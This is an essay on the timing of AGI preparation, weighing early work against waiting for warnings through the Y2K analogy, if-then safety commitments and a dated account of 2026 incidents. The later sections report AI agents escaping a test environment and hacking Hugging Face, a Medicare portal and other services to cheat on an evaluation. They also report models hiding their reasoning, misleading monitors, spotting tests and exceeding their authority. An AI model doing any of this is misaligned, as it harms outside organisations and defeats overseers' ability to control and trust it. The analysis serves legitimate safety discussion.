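We can't tell from the quiet New Year of 2000 whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster. People would have seen roughly the same thing if the danger had been small from the start or if engineers had fixed the dangerous programs in time. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the bug would cause a disaster without repairs, and a 90% chance that repairs would prevent such a disaster. Seeing no disaster should lower her estimate that the danger was real only from 50% to about 47%. If she concludes that it was a hoax, she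 is assuming that the repairs did nothing.

Better evidence comes from what happened when people did not make the repairs. Engineers could set a test computer's clock forward and watch an unrepaired program fail, which showed that the fault was real. But some countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, which suggests that others spent more than they needed to. This does not show that all the repairs were unnecessary, because software companies sold corrected products everywhere, and countries that relied less on old computers had less to repair. Most likely, the repairs prevented real damage and some of the money was wasted.

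The case is better evidence for preparing against a known fault than for preparing against AGI. Programmers knew the date, understood the mechanism and could test each repair, so they had little difficulty foreseeing which work would be useful.

But AGI could produce the same kind of disappointment. If governments spend heavily on safeguards and no catastrophe follows, many people will say the danger was imaginary, and they may be right. Cotton-Barratt thinks the prospect of looking foolish already discourages people from preparing for AGI to arrive early. In his example, an early arrival has a 1% chance today, and in most of the 99% of cases where it doesn't happen, people will look back with better understanding and judge that the chance had been close to zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a mistake, even if it is worth doing on the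 evidence she has. He also warns that if people are too confident in an early date and it passes, it could be harder to get attention for a late arrival.

### A world that earlier AI has already changed

The engineers who repaired computers in the 1990s knew roughly what kind of world those computers would run in, but people preparing for AGI may not know what kind of world it will arrive in. Lizka, who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that discussions of AI risk usually imagine AGI arriving in today's world. Less powerful AI may transform that world first, in which case most preparation could turn out to be nearly worthless. Lizka developed this argument in an article with Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut.

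Work done before the problem appears may be of little use if AI changes the circumstances it was meant for. A campaigner might spend five years drafting a modest AI law that a reluctant parliament could accept. If AI has put millions of people out of work by then, voters may be demanding drastic action, and the campaigner will have no well-developed proposal for it. Similarly, a foundation might train fifty safety researchers, only to find that the scarce skill is now directing thousands of AI systems that do research. Lizka mentions both possibilities in general terms, along with the possibility that governments will be unable to cope. The change in research skills is not far-fetched, since AI already leads about a quarter of the research and development work at Anthropic, by the company's own measure.

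This makes nearsightedness worse than Ord's account suggests, because Ord measured distance in years. If AI changes the world as much in the next five years as other technologies did in the previous fifty, a danger five years away could be as hard to see clearly as one fifty years away. People who expect AGI soon would then lose the time needed for growth without getting a clearer view of the problem.

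Lizka treats the objection as a reason to prepare differently rather than to wait. Working out which changes AI will bring first seems to Lizka at least as important as forecasting when AGI will arrive, though it gets much less attention. People could also try to influence the order of these changes. If tools that help officials reason and negotiate arrived before the most dangerous systems, officials might handle those systems better. A commenter on Lizka's post pointed out that an authoritarian government with the first access to such tools could use them to entrench itself.

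Some kinds of preparation depend less than others on the world staying the same. An official who has spent ten years on AI policy is more adaptable than a detailed emergency plan, which is much the same reason Ord preferred general resources. Even specific research sometimes remains useful after a large change, as it did in the move from Atari games to language models. The objection is strongest against plans that rely on a particular company, law or institution.

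### What people can leave to later AI

If AI will soon do research much faster than people can, perhaps people should leave most of the preparation to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, states this argument and then tries to limit it. According to the argument, many of the problems people worry about will arise only after someone has built superintelligence. If the superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and other preparations won't matter. If it is aligned, it can solve the other problems better than people could. People therefore need to prepare only for alignment.

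*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this for some tasks. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand will make a difference only until it does. Cotton-Barratt's logarithm shows why. Suppose a thousand people work on a problem for five years, and AI then does 100,000 researcher-years of work on it in one year. The people will have done less than 5% of the total work. If the problem's difficulty is spread evenly over three tenfold ranges, as in the earlier example, and the total falls within them, their work raises the chance of success by only about 0.7 percentage points.

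But the argument fails for tasks that must be finished before capable and trustworthy AI is available, and for tasks that AI cannot speed up much. On this account, tasks divide roughly as follows.

| Task | When to do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly leave it | AI will soon do far more |
| Governing nanotechnology | Mostly leave it, but train a few experts | It will probably come late |
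| Preventing a small group from using AI to seize power | Start now | The attempt could come before superintelligence |
| Negotiating treaties and training officials | Start now | Both take years, even with help from AI |
| Setting rules for autonomous weapons and outer space | Start now | Early rules may last for decades |
| Changing rules that keep officials from using advanced AI | Start now | Officials will need its advice at short notice |

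The order of events matters for the risk that a small group seizes power. People who took over a country with the help of moderately capable AI would control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore democracy.

Slow institutions are a problem for a similar reason. A thought experiment from Forethought compresses all the technology of the century after 1925 into a single decade. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI could speed up research by that much, but not elections, a parliament's timetable or an official's understanding of what she is signing.

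Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. They could therefore promise now that whichever gets there first will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Once one of them has won, it will have little reason to make such a promise. The governments would still need a way to make the promise binding, which is a good reason to start negotiating early but also a reason to doubt they will succeed.

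Alignment is the hardest task to classify as work for now or for later. People cannot wait for an aligned superintelligence to tell them how to align superintelligence, but less capable AI can already help with the research. A commenter on Lizka's post noted that it is often easier to check whether a proposal has some property than to produce one that has it. If that holds for alignment, researchers could let AI do much of the work and check the results. The commenter added that misdirection can make it hard to know what to check for. A deceptive AI might pass every test its users had thought of, so at least some people have to develop good tests and learn to interpret them before handing over most of the research.

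## Whether warnings will come in time to act on

Anyone who puts off preparing for AGI is relying on a warning, perhaps a failed test or an alarming accident, to show when preparation has become urgent. Waiting is safe only if the warning comes, people recognise it, and enough time remains to respond.

Even an early warning may not leave enough time. Suppose it comes three years before the danger, and the safeguard takes two years to put in place. If people need six months to recognise the warning and another year to agree on a response, they will finish six months too late. Waiting also works only if a warning comes, people recognise it, and they still have enough time to act. If each of these had an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones had, waiting would work only about half the time.

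### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Richards and colleagues, who oppose making extinction from AI a global priority, are confident that people will get a warning. They begin with the ways in which one species has driven another extinct: competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. They then consider what would have to happen before AI could do any of these things to people:

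- AI could compete with people for resources only if it no longer needed them. At present people supply its electricity, chips and cables, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. To survive alone, it would need machines to run the world's mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres.
- AI could kill people on a huge scale if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, but governments would have to build such weapons first.
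- AI could damage the climate by using far more energy, but people decide whether to build the data centres and power stations.

Richards and colleagues call these steps checkpoints. They argue that automating the whole economy would take a long time, partly because robots improve much more slowly than software, and that people could step in at each stage. They conclude that "we will know in advance" if extinction is becoming a credible danger. They also consider the objection that a superintelligent AI might talk people into building whatever it needed. In response, they propose teaching people to resist manipulation by today's AI, much as companies train staff to spot phishing emails.

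The argument is persuasive about the physical economy, because nobody could automate the world's mines and chip factories overnight or in secret. An AI that had to outlive humanity would therefore need changes that everyone could see.

But an AI might cause a catastrophe even if it could not survive without people. It might pursue a goal that did not depend on its own survival, or misjudge how much it needed people. A terrorist who used AI to design a pathogen would not need automated industry. Nor would an AI that took control and kept people working for it, and that loss of control could be permanent and therefore existential.

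The checkpoints also lack thresholds. Firms automate one warehouse or one mine at a time, and Richards and colleagues do not say what share of the economy would be too much to automate. Someone could watch every step and never know when to object, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People can also foresee a checkpoint and proceed anyway. Richards and colleagues point out that "data centers do not build themselves", but companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

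### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, expects people to see signs of danger and still fail to act on them together. He draws on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. When three ordinary students sat together, five of eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

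Each student looked at the others, saw calm faces and did not want to seem panicky. A fire alarm solves this problem, although it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky thinks there will be signs that AGI is coming, but none that convinces everyone it is ten years away, or even two, because people will always be able to explain a sign away. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they mostly learned that chess was easier for computers than they had assumed. After AlphaGo's victories, they could say the same about Go.

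Yudkowsky doesn't expect experts to see artificial general intelligence coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky argues that people outside the leading project will know less than Wright and Fermi did. He picked cases in which the experts were wrong, and he accepts that others have said "fifty years" and been right. But he thinks a problem feels about equally hard to an expert who cannot yet see the solution, whether it is fifty years away or two.

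At a conference where prominent AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said a robot would not be able to put away clean dishes without breaking them, and the other said AI would not score 80% or 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. A few months later, researchers made a large advance on that test but did not reach 80%.

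Yudkowsky's main prediction, that no warning sign would bring general agreement that AGI was near, has held up fairly well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists tasks that people once proposed as signs that AGI was imminent, including playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI has now done them all, and people still disagree about how close AGI is.

Yudkowsky was less accurate about embarrassment. He expected people to fear looking foolish for saying AGI was near until shortly before it arrived, but by 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were openly calling for slower development, as were more than half of the researchers in one survey. The main obstacles to action now seem to be disagreement about the danger and the amount of money at stake. Yudkowsky could reply that he always allowed for blatant signs just before AGI arrives, but this makes his prediction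 hard to refute until then.

A reader who commented on the essay suggested that people might choose a sign of dangerous AI in advance and train themselves to respond to it. The reader reasoned that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood.

### Choosing the alarm beforehand

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for officials deciding when to act on AI, which changes quickly while evidence about its effects comes slowly. Acting too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report itself came out in February 2026, used evidence published before December 2025, and judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. An official who consulted it in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, would have been relying on evidence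 more than seven months old.

One way round the dilemma is an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to act once a model can do some specified dangerous thing. A strict version works like this:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon.
2. It says in advance what safeguards a model with that capability would need.
3. It tests each new model for the capability.
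4. If a model has the capability, or the developer cannot rule it out, the developer holds the model back until the safeguards are ready.

People who disagree about when a capability will appear can still agree on what to do when it does. Someone who thinks it is thirty years away has little to lose by agreeing. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

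These commitments depend on reliable testing, which has become harder. More models can now distinguish a test from real use or find loopholes in the test, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

The developer also has to keep its word when that hurts its business. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. A company can reasonably fear that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. But the change weakens the commitment when it would matter most, because companies are most tempted to neglect safety in a close race.

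OpenAI had to apply its own commitments that summer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. In September the company concluded that Astra had reached the threshold and began releasing the model, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

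The threshold therefore had a practical effect, since it led to a delay and restrictions. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. The new rules could be better, since OpenAI wrote the old ones before it had a model like Astra. Still, a threshold is a weak guarantee if the company can change the consequences just as a model reaches it.

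### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services to cheat on a test of their hacking abilities, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

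OpenAI gave the July dates in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and Press Trust of India reported the date of the September incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 9 |
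| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | 38 |
| 28 August | OpenAI lifts the hold on its largest planned training run | 48 |
| 20 September | A model in training gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses again | 71 |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training its most capable models | 82 |

The attack had ended a week before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, and by then Hugging Face had already told the public about it. Agents trying to do lasting damage would have had that week to do it.

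OpenAI reacted faster in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the restart came 11 days after the pause began, which means OpenAI paused on the day of the incident. However, it did not announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days after it happened.

The other incident took much longer to come to light. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The agents accessed the portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later, and the government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the access. By then, OpenAI had known for 10 to 40 days.

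The agents gained access to the Medicare portal 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI learned of this only after the attack. If it had noticed in June, it would have had about three weeks' warning that its agents could reach outside systems without permission.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed another six incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Ten days later Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of the incidents may turn out to be trivial, but with so many under investigation, companies seem to have let their agents do far more than anyone had properly checked.

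### Pauses, promises and talks

The AI companies responded first. OpenAI says that immediately after the Hugging Face incident it stopped using its frontier models in research runs that could execute code, and that its stricter security has caused "great cost and delays". During the September pause, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted research systems. They found several, including some that led to the open internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before restarting training. It says the agents found no easy route that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors.

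The repairs missed some vulnerabilities. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research announced several new ones in OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. Outside access was useful, but outsiders were still finding problems in systems that OpenAI had already judged safe enough to use.

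Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Less than eight weeks later, on 19 November, Zvi's *AI #195* listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as new models. Shelving one model did little to delay the next, though OpenAI may have fixed the problem in the newer version.

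Anthropic then postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for a new model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the delay will last at least six weeks and no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. This is the clearest case of a company acting before anything had gone wrong with the model. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier, so although a company may break or rewrite a binding promise, it may also hold back without one.

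Governments responded with non-binding agreements. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. The Associated Press reported that it called for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

A few days earlier, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to begin talks on superintelligence by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to use a summit in Shenzhen that month to compare methods of testing models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should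 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other. It does not limit what either country may build, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

### Whether the warnings worked

These events lend a good deal of support to the view that people will cope with problems as they appear. The warnings came before any great harm. Companies stopped valuable work, admitted embarrassing failures and let outsiders look for more. OpenAI's response time fell from nine days in July to less than one day in September. The White House accord came 71 days after OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack, whereas the EU took more than five years to begin enforcing its rules on general-purpose models.

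But companies can sign a voluntary accord quickly because it commits them to so little. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and more capable models followed both. The companies decided when to stop and restart and, for the most part, what to tell the public. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that by 30 November the leaders of both companies were citing their pauses in calls for stricter rules. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act.

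The incidents also give a biased picture of how well people detect problems, because the record leaves out any problem that nobody noticed, such as an AI successfully hiding its activity. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to the report, staff had also found the systems difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. The employees are anonymous and outsiders cannot check their accounts, but if they are right, the companies are losing one of their main sources of warning.

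Faster detection helps much more with some dangers than with others. If an attack lasts three days, a company that notices on the first day may still be able to stop it, but by the ninth day the attack is over. Noticing a danger eight days sooner makes almost no difference if the safeguard against it takes eight years to build. The events of 2026 are therefore encouraging evidence that companies can learn to contain their agents more quickly, but much weaker evidence that people could wait for a warning before starting to write laws, train experts or solve alignment and still finish in time.

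On balance, the record suggests that AI systems will at least sometimes fail visibly before they become catastrophic, and that people will respond. It gives little reason to think their response will be enough.

### Why the incidents do not show that AI can cause extinction

To kill everyone, an AI that can break into a company's computers would also need to keep running while people tried to shut it down, and it would need weapons or some other way to reach people all over the world. OpenAI's agents showed neither ability. They were running on OpenAI's own computers, and the company moved to contain them once it knew what they were doing.

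OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, so they were already trying to break into something when they went beyond the targets they had permission to attack. This is alarming, but it is more like cheating in an exam than planning to seize power.

The incidents do bear on whether capable AI systems will ignore limits that get in the way of a task. Anyone who regarded this as pure speculation in 2025 should take it more seriously now. But the events of summer 2026 provide little evidence about the physical obstacles that lead Richards and colleagues to doubt that AI could cause extinction.

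*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical warning shot. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face was one. But someone else could describe it as an ordinary security failure, in which a company tested hacking software on computers it had not isolated properly. Both descriptions fit the facts, which makes the attack the kind of ambiguous evidence that Yudkowsky compared to smoke. It persuaded many people who were already worried, but it did not settle whether the danger was real.

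### Whether a later pause would be harder

Some people, like Bostrom, would rather save a pause for when AI reaches roughly human level. One argument for waiting is that such AI could greatly speed up safety research.

But AI will also be worth far more by then. A system that could do most office work would earn enormous sums, and its owners would have a strong incentive to lobby against a halt. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, so it now has outside shareholders who expect a return. Each company would weigh a certain loss from stopping against an uncertain chance of catastrophe, and could easily persuade itself that the chance was small.

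A later pause might also be harder to enforce. AI that can speed up safety research can speed up work on more powerful AI too, and probably by more, since gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. If a few people with a good model could do what now takes a large company, inspectors would have many more places to check.

Competition already limits how long a company can wait. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, and he regards even Anthropic's six-week delay as substantial. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he puts their lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. A year-long pause would use up either lead entirely unless competitors paused too.

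Some developments could make a later pause easier. If AI had put millions of people out of work, voters might demand one. Clearer evidence of danger could persuade some who now doubt it. Investors may also be less hostile than companies fear. Anthropic's shares fell below their original price in premarket trading on the day Axios published the employees' warnings, then rose 15.9% six days later, on the day the company announced its delay. This is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company for waiting.

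Suppose only one pause were possible, and a month's pause when AI reaches human level would reduce the risk three times as much as a month's pause now. Aiming for the later pause would be better only if it were more than a third as likely to happen as a pause now. Nobody knows how much more a later pause would help or how the chances compare. But people can make a later pause more likely by agreeing beforehand on what would trigger it, who would inspect the data centres and when work could resume. Anthropic's delay has no such agreement, and in January the company will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress on safety to start training.
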